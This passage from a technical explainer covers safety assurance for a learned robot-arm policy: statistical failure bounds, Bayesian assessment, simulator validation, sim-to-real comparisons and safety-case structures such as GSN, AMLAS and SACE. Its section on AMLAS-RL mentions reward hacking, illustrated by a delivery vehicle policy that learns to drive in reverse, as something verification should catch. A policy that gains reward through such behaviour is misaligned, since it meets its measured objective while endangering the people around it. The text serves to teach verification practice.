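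An adaptive search can do much better than this because it spreads its runs unevenly. In the simplest version of the model, where every group is equally likely to reveal the fault, chosen tests outperform random ones whenever a chosen scenario is more likely to fail than a random one. The searches described earlier easily meet this condition for the failures they find, but they may not meet it for the failures that matter most in use, which may be common and only mildly dangerous.

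The model also assumes that a fix removes the fault completely and adds no new one. This is a fair simplification for a line of code but optimistic for an arm policy, because retraining changes all of the policy's weights. In that case, the assumption makes whichever method finds more faults look better than it is.

Zhao and colleagues present these as proof-of-concept models, not as a finished certification procedure. Their main practical recommendation is to base the rule for stopping a test campaign on how much remaining risk the assessor will accept. For the handover robot, that means ending the campaign when the upper bound falls below 1 in 100,000, rather than when coverage reaches 95% or the search stops finding failures.

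### Statistical verification of neural robot policies

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds the failure-free bound into the training of neural controllers for two classic problems: keeping a pole upright on a moving cart and flying a four-rotor drone to a given point. A program trains each controller in simulation and then tests it on newly drawn scenarios. If any run breaks a safety limit or falls short of a performance floor, the program adds that scenario to the training set, retrains the controller and restarts verification from zero. Once a controller passes, the program widens the range of starting conditions and repeats the process.

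The team set both the permitted failure probability and the permitted chance of error to 1%, which by the formula above requires about 460 runs without a failure. The final controllers passed on larger ranges than those for which a conventional linear controller had a mathematical guarantee, 6.14 times as large for the cart and 224.04 times as large for the drone. All four controllers trained with standard reinforcement learning methods failed the verification. On the enlarged ranges, they broke the safety limits in 7% to 20% of scenarios with the cart and in 15% to 54% with the drone. Their average scores had nevertheless levelled off during training as expected, so an average score is evidently a poor guide to rare failures.

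Restarting the count after each repair is good practice, because evidence about the old controller doesn't carry over to the new one. But each attempt brings another 1% chance that a bad controller passes by luck. If a manufacturer tested 20 bad controllers, the chance that at least one would pass would be 18%. A manufacturer that expects many attempts should divide the permitted error among them in advance.

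A 1% failure rate is also far above the handover robot's target of 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating that target with the same 99% confidence would take about 460,000 runs without a failure. This is feasible in a fast simulator, but the team would have to restart the count after every failure.

Curcio and colleagues also drew starting conditions uniformly, so every part of the range was equally likely, which is rarely true in real use. If some conditions are up to five times as common in use as under uniform sampling, a verified failure rate of at most 1% guarantees only that the rate in use is at most 5%. Their verified controllers worked well on a real cart and a real drone, even in the wind from a powerful fan. But a cart controller that had passed verification only for the smallest range couldn't stabilise the pole when the team deployed it. Such a certificate applies to the simulated scenarios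 the program sampled from.

### Counting what the assessor already knows

The failure-free test does not use anything the assessor knew beforehand, such as the quality of the development process or the record of similar robots. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. The assessor expresses it as a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates the prior with the test results. However, hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and its details can change the outcome.

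In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the parts of the prior that the evidence supports, for instance "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in a million". Many complete priors are consistent with this statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion after the test.

For the handover robot, the least favourable prior puts 90% on a rate of exactly 1 in a million, the worst value in the good range, and 10% on a rate just above the target of 1 in 100,000, where a faulty robot would be hardest to detect. After *n* clean handovers, the assessor's confidence that the robot meets the target is

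0.9e^(−*n*/1,000,000) / [0.9e^(−*n*/1,000,000) + 0.1e^(−*n*/100,000)]

This reaches 95% at about 83,000 handovers, compared with 300,000 for the plain test. If the assessor is only 50% sure beforehand, it takes about 327,000, so prior knowledge reduces the testing needed only when it is strong.

The method's caution can greatly increase the amount of testing required. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives the number of demands needed to support a claim that software has about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. With a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally plausible, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor commits to only three pieces of that prior, the number rises to 46,861. One failure raises the totals to 9,229 and 52,320.

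Littlewood and Wright found that, after a fault is fixed, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start a new count. For a learned controller, even this may not be cautious enough, since retraining can make the robot worse.

How a team records failures also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a vehicle's safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. Their assessor starts out 90% sure that the monitor meets a very strict target and needs to be 95% sure. Separating the two types of failure in the log makes no difference until a failure occurs. After one failure, an assessor who doesn't know its type can still regain 95% confidence if enough successes follow. An assessor who knows the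 type can never regain it if the prior evidence covers only the total failure rate. That evidence leaves open the possibility that a good monitor practically never fails in that way, so a single such failure counts as proof that the monitor isn't good.

A vague log leaves the assessor with less information but more confidence, which is the kind of optimism that Salako and Muhammad warn against. The handover team should log whether the monitor missed a worker or stopped unnecessarily, and gather prior evidence about each type of error.

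The hardest part for this robot is justifying the 90%. Learned arm policies have no long service record, and no formula converts a thorough adversarial search into a prior probability. A search that found most of the planted faults but nothing in the real controller is a reasonable basis for more confidence. But the calculation is worthless if the assessor chooses 90% because 83,000 handovers fit the budget.

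### What breaks the bounds

All of these bounds assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300,000 simulated handovers come from 3,000 virtual workers with 100 handovers each, and that whether the arm fails depends mostly on the worker's hands and habits. Then the team has in effect tested 3,000 workers. The rule of three shows only that the arm fails with fewer than 1 in 1,000 workers, a much weaker bound than 1 in 100,000. The team can either draw a new worker, part and lighting for each run or count workers instead of handovers.

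According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that if the prior evidence is weak and correlation can't be ruled out, more clean runs can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence. This can happen because a very long streak of clean runs also fits a system that is slightly too unreliable but whose failures come in clusters, with the streak falling between two clusters.

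The operational distribution is harder to correct, because the team can only learn it by watching real handovers. A situation that never appears in 50,000 filmed handovers could still occur in as many as 6 of 100,000. If the arm failed every time, that situation alone would produce a failure rate six times the target. One million simulated runs "from normal use" don't help if the simulator's model of normal use comes from that film. To rule out such situations by film alone, the team would need about 300,000 handovers, as many as in the plain test of the robot. But filming people who pass parts to one another is much safer than testing the robot, and the film remains useful when the arm policy changes. Workers may behave differently towards a robot than towards a colleague, so some of the film has to come from supervised trials with the robot itself.

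A team may also be tempted to keep testing until the result is good. Suppose it restarts the count after every failure, changes nothing that matters, and stops after 300,000 clean handovers in a row. A robot with twice the permitted failure rate will reach that streak after about 20 million handovers on average. That would take decades on a real robot, but a large computing cluster might manage it in a few weeks, so simulation makes this mistake more likely. An assessor who sees only the final streak can't detect the mistake, which is why the log has to include every attempt.

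Changing the definition of failure after the test has a similar effect. If 2 of 300,000 runs end in a hazardous contact, the upper bound is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ and the robot misses its target. If someone decides that those two contacts were only brushes against a sleeve, the bound falls to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and the robot passes. That decision may be correct, because some simulated failures are artefacts, such as an elbow passing through a shelf. But the team should write the rule for excluding runs before the test, apply it to passes as well as failures, and leave borderline cases to someone who doesn't know how they affect the result.

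The boundary of the region in the worked estimate needs the same protection. If 3 of the million runs outside it had failed, the team could have redrawn the boundary to include them and again reported no failures outside. The team should instead report the 3 failures, which raise the upper bound outside the region from 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁶. The total is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the robot misses its target. The team may add the new region to its list, but it then has to draw another million runs to test the new boundary.

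## Showing that simulated results hold for the real robot

The estimate of at most 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ hazardous contacts per handover is for a simulated arm handing parts to simulated workers. To use it in a claim about the warehouse, the manufacturer has to show that the real robot behaves enough like the simulated one. The reality gap can make the estimate too high or too low.

### False alarms and misses

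If the team runs the same handover in the simulator and on the real robot, the pair of results has four possible outcomes.

| | Real robot passes | Real robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation passes | Agreement | Miss |
| Simulation fails | False alarm | Confirmed failure |

A false alarm wastes engineers' time and may lead them to retrain a policy that was fine. A miss is more dangerous because nobody investigates a handover that passed. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who call the effect of misses "false confidence", recommend reporting how often each kind of disagreement occurs. A single agreement figure can be misleading when failures are rare. If the real robot fails in 1 of 1,000 handovers and the simulator passes all of them, the two agree 99.9% of the time even though the simulator missed every failure.

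Only a false alarm can undermine a claim that a certain failure exists, and replaying the scenario on the real robot can show whether the failure is real. It is much harder to support a claim that failures are rare, because that requires ruling out failures the simulation missed.

### Why a search collects simulator errors

An adversarial search keeps the scenarios that score as most dangerous, and a simulator error that exaggerates danger raises the score just as a real weakness does. For example, a simulator can overestimate contact forces. Many simulators let two bodies overlap slightly and then push them apart with a force that grows with the overlap, like a spring. For the free hand described earlier, with a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, a contact at 0.25 metres per second should compress the hand by about 0.7 millimetres and peak at 52 newtons. But if the simulator updates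 only every 10 milliseconds, the part can sink 2.5 millimetres into the hand between two updates. The first force it calculates is then 188 newtons, more than three times the correct peak.

The overlap depends on when the contact falls between updates, so in a random run it is usually smaller than the maximum. An optimiser that adjusts the worker's walking speed in tiny steps can find the timing that produces the largest overlap. The report would then list a crushing force that would not occur in a real collision.

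In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) list inaccurate contact physics, wrong friction values, and mismatched lighting and textures as sources of the gap between simulation and reality for robot arms. They note that current learned policies can be sensitive to these errors.

The search does not tend to find misses, which are tests the robot passes in simulation but would fail in reality. If the simulator makes a contact too gentle or gives the policy an unrealistically clear view of the hand, the score is low and the search moves elsewhere. An adversarial campaign can therefore produce many false alarms but almost no information about misses. To look for misses, the team also has to replay some of the simulated passes on the real robot.

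Some false alarms are easy to remove. The team can rerun each failure with a shorter time step, then in a simulator with a different physics engine, and treat any failure that disappears as suspect. A failure that persists still needs a test on the real robot because, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, agreement between simulators doesn't imply agreement with reality. For example, both engines might model a sleeve as a rigid tube.

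### Replaying simulated failures on a test track

An early experiment that counted both kinds of error used a self-driving car. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a detailed digital copy of a Californian test track. In the scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. A program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. In 2% of 1,294 simulated runs, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which the team counted as unsafe.

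The team then chose seven cases for the track: two simulated failures, three passes with settings close to failing ones, and two passes far from any failure. They ran these cases 23 times with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

| | Real run safe | Real run unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation passed (5 cases) | 14 | 1 |
| Simulation failed (2 cases) | 3 | 5 |

In one of the unsafe runs, the car braked, repeatedly inched forward and then hit the pedestrian dummy. The car's perception software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

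The simulation worked well for choosing track tests. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs, so finding five unsafe runs out of eight was a good use of their time.

The results provide much weaker evidence about misses. With one miss in 15 runs, the true miss rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence, even if the runs were independent and representative, which they weren't. In the missed run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Requiring a larger margin in simulation would not have caught this case, because 5.85 metres was the second-largest of the seven simulated distances. The warning sign was that its settings were close to those of known failures.

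Part of the disagreement between the simulation and the track came from how the track test was run. Staff started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so the timing varied, and five runs of one case produced minimum distances from about 3 to 14 metres. Fremont and colleagues therefore fed the timings recorded on the track back into the simulator. The simulated car still took sharper turns than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope imprecisely. They concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

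The driving software dated from 2019, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The study's design is still a good model for the handover robot, whose maker could replay failures, near-failures and clear passes several times each.

### Assessing the simulator

A simulator is credible when there is good reason to trust that it is accurate enough for one stated use. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue et al., 2026) compares five frameworks for assessing credibility, including a NASA standard and the EU's rules for automated vehicles. The frameworks differ in rigour, but their main steps are similar enough to apply to the handover robot.

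The team starts by writing down the simulator's intended use, for example "to predict whether the force on an adult's hand exceeds the limit when the arm moves at up to 0.25 metres per second". A simulator good enough for this purpose may be useless for predicting whether the gripper will drop a casting.

The next step is verification, which checks whether the program solves its equations correctly and doesn't require a robot. The team can simulate the simple collision above, which should give 52 newtons, and keep halving the time step until the result stops changing. This check would expose the faulty contact force in an afternoon.

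Validation compares the simulator with the real world. To validate individual parts, the team could press the gripper's pad against a force sensor at several speeds, pull objects out of the gripper to measure friction, time the camera and the brakes, and run the arm policy on real and simulated images of the same hand. The measurements should be new, because a simulator will match the data engineers used to tune it.

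Testers also need to measure the conditions of a physical test. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from an outdoor facility that sprays artificial rain on vehicle sensors. Settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. A tester who relied on the setting would have overstated the heaviest rain by 60%. Similarly, a lamp in the warehouse that provides 50 lux at the shelf may provide much less at the worker's hand.

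The team also has to validate the simulation as a whole by running complete handovers with the policy in control and a dummy hand that measures force. Recorded camera footage can't replace these runs, because the camera's view changes when the policy moves the arm, and a recording can't reflect those changes.

The comparison lets the team estimate the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the measured forces were always within 15% of the simulated ones and the limit is 140 newtons. If the simulated force is 110 newtons, the real force could be at most about 127, which passes. If the simulated force is 130 newtons, the real force could be about 150, so the team should record that run as unresolved and measure the force in the laboratory.

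Sensitivity analysis helps the team decide which simulator inaccuracies are worth correcting. The simplest version starts from a single point and slightly changes one simulator setting at a time. For 12 settings, such as friction, stiffness and delay, this takes 13 runs, but the result may not hold far from the starting point. The Morris method repeats the procedure from random starting points. With 20 starting points, it takes 260 runs. It also reveals settings whose influence varies across the range, although it doesn't measure their interactions precisely. If friction matters far more than the stiffness of the table, the team can measure friction next.

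Finally, the team states the conditions in which the simulation is valid, such as speeds up to 0.25 metres per second and dry cotton sleeves, but not wet gloves. These limits matter more for adversarial tests than for ordinary ones, because an adversarial search tends to produce extreme values, where measurements are usually scarce. The team can confine the generator to the validated range, or let it go further and treat any failure there as something to check on the real robot, though a pass outside the range is very weak evidence.

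### Credible parts in an untested combination

A simulator of the handover robot combines models of the arm, gripper, camera, sleeve and worker, perhaps from several suppliers. Barbedienne and colleagues argue that the combination may not be credible even if every model is, because errors acceptable in each model can add up to an unacceptable error. They found that none of the five frameworks has a systematic method for dealing with this problem.

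Suppose the simulated delays for the camera, policy computer and brakes may each be wrong by 10 milliseconds. When a worker and the arm approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, each error shifts the stopping point by 2.6 centimetres. If all three errors are in the same direction, the shift is 7.8 centimetres, and the real arm could hit a worker whom the simulated arm narrowly missed.

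One successful comparison of the whole robot is not enough either, because errors can cancel. A simulated camera that is too slow and simulated brakes that are too strong may together reproduce the measured stopping distance at one speed. They won't do so at other speeds, because the distance covered during a delay grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed.

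Barbedienne and colleagues also object that the frameworks rely largely on what model builders report about their own work, and that measurements of the complete system are often unavailable, especially early in design. The lack of measurements is less serious here, since a manufacturer seeking certification has a finished robot to measure. It should test the complete robot at several speeds and in several kinds of handover. Tests of the parts are still worthwhile because they show why the complete simulation matches the robot and give the assessor some reason to trust the simulator between the tested conditions.

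### How vehicle rules admit simulation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It allows simulation as part of the authority's check of the manufacturer's safety concept, particularly for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or road. The manufacturer must show what the simulator covers, that it is valid for the scenario in question and that its results correlate with physical tests.

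The Regulation also prohibits approval based solely on simulation. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests relevant to the vehicle's operating domain. These include keeping in lane for at least five minutes and avoiding a pedestrian dummy that crosses at 5 kilometres per hour. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and other parameters, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare only for known tests.

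A separate part of the Regulation sets out principles for assessing credibility. They cover how the simulator is managed, how experienced its users are, where its data come from, and verification, validation and uncertainty. The manufacturer must store every version of the simulator that produced data for certification. The assessment should end by defining the "envelope" within which the simulator may support approval. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements and test scenarios for automated valet parking but left the provisions on simulation unchanged.

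Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, also accepts virtual tests. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, its protocol combines a check of the simulation model with physical verification. It permits idealised perception, meaning that the simulated car may receive correct information about its surroundings instead of interpreting sensor data. They note that such a test can't establish that perception is robust. A similar shortcut would invalidate the handover robot's cuff scenario, because a sleeve could never hide the worker's fingers if the simulator gave the arm policy their exact position.

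These rules don't bind the robot's manufacturer, but it could divide the work with the assessor in the same way. The manufacturer would submit simulated predictions for the whole validated range, and the assessor would then pick perhaps 50 handovers and watch them on the real robot. Because the predictions come first, nobody could tune the simulator to fit the assessor's choices.

### What researchers have compared

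Research on the gap between simulation and reality is extensive, but relatively little of it measures the outcomes an assessor would ask about. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies of automated driving published since 2018. Of these, 179 tried to reduce the gap, and 132 compared simulation directly with reality. Only 34 reported safety outcomes, such as collisions, and 8 reported pass or fail results or how often the system disengaged.

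Many studies instead measured how closely simulated images or vehicle movements resembled real ones. A more realistic image may not change the car's behaviour, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car is already braking late. To show whether a discrepancy matters, a study would have to trace its effect through the car's behaviour to the test result. The mapping could not establish how many studies did this, but only 61 combined measurements from at least two of four families (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and only three covered all four. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared sets of paired simulated and physical runs that report the full table of passes and failures. A robot maker would benefit from such a set for handovers, but for now it will probably have to collect its own.

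Recent work on robot arms gives some reason to trust simulation to show whether a change makes a real arm better or worse, but not to trust the failure rates it produces. The altered plugs that Goel and colleagues found in simulation also made a real arm fail, and the model that Liao and colleagues retrained on simulated failures improved on hardware too. Badithela and colleagues cite growing evidence that simulators rank policies in much the same order as real trials do, which helps in choosing between two versions of the arm policy. But a simulator that showed only a tenth of each policy's failures would still rank the policies perfectly, even though its failure rates would all be ten times too low.

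Video-predicting world models also produce rankings that correlate with real ones, and they take less work to set up than a physics simulator. But Badithela and colleagues warn that these models still hallucinate and have trouble reproducing real dynamics, and they leave measuring how well individual predictions match paired real trials to future work. A world model that reproduces its recordings faithfully can still be wrong when the arm does something that no recording contains, and adversarial search is designed to make the arm do such things.

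### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Badithela and colleagues' own method, SureSim, accepts that the simulator is wrong and measures by how much. It uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many cheap predictions with a small number of trustworthy measurements. The team draws *n* + *N* situations at random from those the robot will meet and simulates all of them. It then picks *n* of them at random and repeats those on the real robot. If *Y* is the real score in a situation and *f* the simulated one, the estimate of the average real score is

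μ̂ = (1/*n*) Σ (*Yᵢ* − *fᵢ*) + (1/(*n* + *N*)) Σ *fᵢ*

The first sum covers the *n* paired trials, and the second covers all the simulated trials. The second term is the estimate from simulation alone, and the first term corrects it.

Suppose the team simulates 760 handovers and the average score is 0.80. In the 60 that it also tries on the real robot, the simulated average is 0.78 and the real average is 0.70. The correction is −0.08, so the estimate is 0.72. If the simulator is too optimistic by the same amount everywhere, the correction removes the error.

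The method saves real trials only if *Y* − *f* varies less than *Y* does. If real and simulated scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference is

Var(*Y* − *f*) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

This is smaller than σ² only when the correlation exceeds 0.5. It is 0.56σ² at a correlation of 0.72 and 0.82σ² at 0.59. At −0.05 it is 2.1σ², so using the simulator makes the estimate worse.

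Badithela and colleagues found those correlations when they tested two policies on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested how well it handled other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the correlation averaged 0.72. The 90% confidence interval for the average score shrank from 0.187 to 0.16, and the team needed over 25% fewer hardware trials than without simulation.

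The other policy was π₀, a large pretrained model that the team had adapted to seven objects. When the objects started from any of four positions, the correlation was 0.59, and the method saved over 20% of the hardware trials. When the team left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the savings disappeared. Whether the simulator gave useful predictions thus depended on which starting positions were included, even with the same robot and policy.

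More simulation can't make up for a poor match. The team increased the number of simulated trials to 50,000 by reusing objects, but the interval stopped shrinking at a width determined by the 60 pairs. This limit is desirable in safety work because it prevents a manufacturer from increasing confidence through computing time alone.

Two details need attention before anyone uses the method for certification. The guarantee assumes that all the situations come from the same real distribution, but the additional simulated objects came from digital libraries because there is no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models. The team also adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy succeeded as often as possible. The correction removes the resulting bias from an average score, but making the same adjustment before an adversarial search could hide failures caused by dim light.

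The method also works better for ordinary success rates than for rare accidents. An interval 0.16 wide is 16,000 times the handover robot's target of 1 in 100,000. If none of the 60 real trials contains a hazardous contact, the correction cannot account for the contacts that the simulator misses. Even if the 25% reduction in real trials carried over to rare failures, the target would still require 225,000 real handovers instead of 300,000.

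### What 300 paired trials can show

A short calculation shows how far paired trials can carry a claim about rare failures. Let *S* mean that a handover fails in simulation and *R* that the same handover fails in reality. Every real failure either appears in simulation or doesn't, so

*P*(*R*) = *P*(*R* and *S*) + *P*(*R* and not *S*) ≤ *P*(*S*) + *P*(*R* and not *S*)

The real failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus the miss rate, which is the chance that the real robot fails where the simulation passed.

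Suppose the team runs 300 representative handovers in both forms and finds no miss. By the rule of three, the miss rate is below 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. The bound on the real failure rate is then

6.3 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 ≈ 0.01

The 1% bound is a thousand times the target. The million simulated runs behind the first term have almost no effect on it. If none of the 300 real handovers failed, they would give the same bound without any simulation.

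Running more paired trials helps only slowly. The simulated bound leaves 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ of the target for misses, and staying within that would take about 810,000 paired trials without a miss. Testing the real robot alone takes 300,000 trials. Paired testing takes more because the formula counts every simulated failure as a real one, which leaves only part of the target for misses.

This calculation discards most of the data because it uses only the verdicts from each pair and ignores the two measured forces. If the forces never differed by more than 10 newtons in 300 pairs, and a simulated contact stays 50 newtons below the limit, a miss would require an error five times as large as any the team has seen. This is good evidence that the simulator handles ordinary contacts well. But it supports a rate of 1 in 100,000 only if large errors have the same causes as small ones. A large error could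 have a different cause, such as a glove sticking to the gripper's pad, and 300 trials may well not include it. The driving experiment produced a surprise of this kind within a handful of runs.

### Narrowing the gap without a million trials

A physical argument can achieve what more trials can't. Suppose the monitor's speed cap and the contact measurements show that the arm can exceed the force limit only if the hand has no room to move away. Suppose film also shows that this is the case in at most 1 of every 1,000 handovers. The arm may then fail in 1 of every 100 such handovers, because

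0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

The team can test that rate with 300 real trials in which a dummy hand rests against a shelf, provided the trials represent the ways hands really get trapped. The number of trials is the same as before, but the result is a thousand times stronger because physics and film supply the rest of the evidence. The example makes no allowance for error in the film or the argument, so a real team would need a wider margin. It would also have to repeat the argument for other parts of the body within reach, such as the face of a worker who leans over to look, because force limits differ between body parts.

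Targeted tests are a better way to find misses with a small number of real trials. The best candidates are passes whose settings are close to known failures, handovers where two simulators disagree, and anything that involves cloth, friction or poor light. The only miss on the test track came from a near-failure. Trials chosen this way can't be used to estimate the overall miss rate unless the team can reweight them, as in importance sampling. Badithela and colleagues suggest a similar extension of SureSim that would concentrate real trials where the gap is larger.

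Testing over a wider range of conditions than the robot will need to handle can also help, as it did for the cart controllers of Curcio and colleagues. If a team estimates a delay of 120 milliseconds and the real delay is longer, a handover policy that passed with simulated delays of up to 200 milliseconds is more likely to cope. Testing over a wider range makes missed failures less likely, though nobody can say by how much.

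The manufacturer could also automate the real trials. Ten arms, each making 60 handovers an hour with dummy hands, would complete 300,000 in 500 hours, or about three weeks nonstop. This would remove the simulated physics, but the dummy hands would still be a model of real people, who can flinch, grab or look away. The team would also have to repeat the trials each time it retrained the policy.

It is often easier for the manufacturer to make a narrower claim. Reproducing the cuff failure once on the real robot shows that the failure is real, and a few dozen real handovers with different sleeves, alongside thousands of simulated ones, may be enough to show that a contact sensor has fixed it. Neither claim requires a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, and the manufacturer can rely on the monitor to enforce the limit on contact force.

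## Writing the safety argument

The maker of the handover robot now has search logs, failure-rate bounds and paired trials. For a safety case of the kind UL 4600 requires, someone has to write down which claim each result supports and why. The text must be clear enough that an assessor who disagrees can point to the step they think fails.

Safety engineers often draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) in England maintains. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines an argument as a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim. Witulski (2016) applied GSN to commercial parts in spacecraft and gave plain equivalents for its terms.

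| GSN term | Plain equivalent | Example for the handover robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Claim | The arm stops within 5 millimetres of touching a covered hand |
| Strategy | Inference | Argue separately about gloves, sleeves and bandages |
| Solution | Evidence | Results of 20,000 runs on a new test set |
| Context | Background | Version 7 of the arm policy, in the warehouse |
| Justification | Rationale | Why 5 millimetres is a suitable limit |
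| Assumption | Claim without support | Workers wear only the gloves their employer issues |

The diagram branches down from one top claim to the evidence. A small black square on a link, called an assurance claim point, means that the link needs its own argument for trusting it. The argument that the simulator is credible belongs at such a point, on the link between the simulated runs and the claim about the real arm.

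### Recording doubts

A safety case should also contain the reasons for doubting it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to record them. A doubt may start out as vague as "something is missing here". Until someone investigates it, the claim it points to counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that one, including the top-level claim.

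Suppose a reviewer of the handover robot's case is worried about clothing. The team states the worry as a specific defeater: "A loose sleeve can catch on the gripper, and the simulator can't show it." If laboratory tests with real sleeves show that none catches, the team has refuted the defeater and the claim stands. If some do catch, the defeater is sustained, and the team has to change the argument and perhaps the robot, for example by covering the gripper's joint. It may also openly accept the problem as a remaining risk, but only if the risk is small enough. In each case the team keeps the defeater on file and records how it responded, so the next engineer with the same worry doesn't have to start again.

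Adversarial tests are a natural source of defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong. A confirmed failure immediately shows that a defeater is valid, but a search that finds no failures can refute only a narrow defeater, such as "the arm fails with this type of glove in dim light", and only to the extent that the search could have found such failures.

GSN diagrams can show all this too. According to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), a dashed arrow now marks a challenge, and a cross marks a claim or link that a challenge has defeated.

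### Guidance for the learned part and for the whole robot

Researchers at the University of York have published guidance with argument patterns that a manufacturer can fill in. The guidance has no legal force, but a team that uses it doesn't have to invent a structure for its safety argument.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a single learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing requirements for the model, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument, so the team writes the safety case while it builds the component.

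Adversarial search suits the verification stage. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to be challenging and "gathered using an adversarial mindset". The data may contain more difficult cases than ordinary use would, as long as they are realistic. Verification must also be independent of development, as in the stop-sign example for ISO/PAS 8800.

AMLAS focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. A policy trained by imitation partly fits, because each recorded image comes with a recorded movement. But once the policy controls the arm, a small error changes what the camera sees next, so the team has to judge whole sequences of movements.

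Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt the six stages to reinforcement learning and call the result AMLAS-RL. A reinforcement learning policy generates its own data by acting, so they replace the fixed data sets with three plans, for training, internal tests and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan and does not share it with the developers. Verification should also check for reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward through undesirable behaviour. One of their examples is a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load.

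The method was tested on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, collide with an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 500 random trials, it reached the goal 60.8% of the time, collided in 5.4% of missions and averaged 15.51 steps in unsafe zones. The verification team then started 250 trials within 0.3 metres of the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6%, collisions rose to 7.6% and time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, so the vehicle missed the requirements for success and time in unsafe zones, both of which it had met in the random trials.

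The drop in success is weak evidence, because a vehicle with a true success rate of 60% would do this badly in 250 trials about a quarter of the time. Similarly, a success rate of 60.8% in 500 trials doesn't establish a true rate of at least 60%. The time in unsafe zones rose by half, which is harder to attribute to chance. Imrie and colleagues leave tests on a physical robot to future work, so their example doesn't yet cover the step from simulation to hardware.

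The third piece of guidance, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole machine. It starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and divides this into one claim about the system's operating domain and another about what happens outside it. The second claim would require the maker of the handover robot to explain what the robot does on an open day, when workers bring their children to the warehouse. SACE leaves the details of learned components to AMLAS. It covers only work done before deployment, and it assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe".

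### What SACE's 2026 revision changed

Version 1.1 of SACE, dated 27 July 2026, is the first revision since 2022. Most of the changes are in Stage 8, on verification.

| | Version 1 (2022) | Version 1.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Choose testing, mathematical proof or both | Also justify how all the activities together give adequate verification |
| Planned tests and the reasons for them | In the verification log | In a new verification plan |
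| Verification log | Activities and their rationale | What people did, when and who did it, with problems, repairs and decisions made during testing |
| Simulation | Justify that the test environment is representative | Also justify that the simulation tools and models are valid enough for the claims |
| Argument about tests | The tests passed, were sufficient and used a representative platform | Also argue that the testing was trustworthy |

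The separate plan and log are especially useful for an adversarial campaign because an assessor can compare them. If the plan sets a budget of 20,000 runs and the log contains 26,000, the team has to explain the extra 6,000. The log also supports the new claim about trustworthy testing, since it shows whether suitable people and tools did the work.

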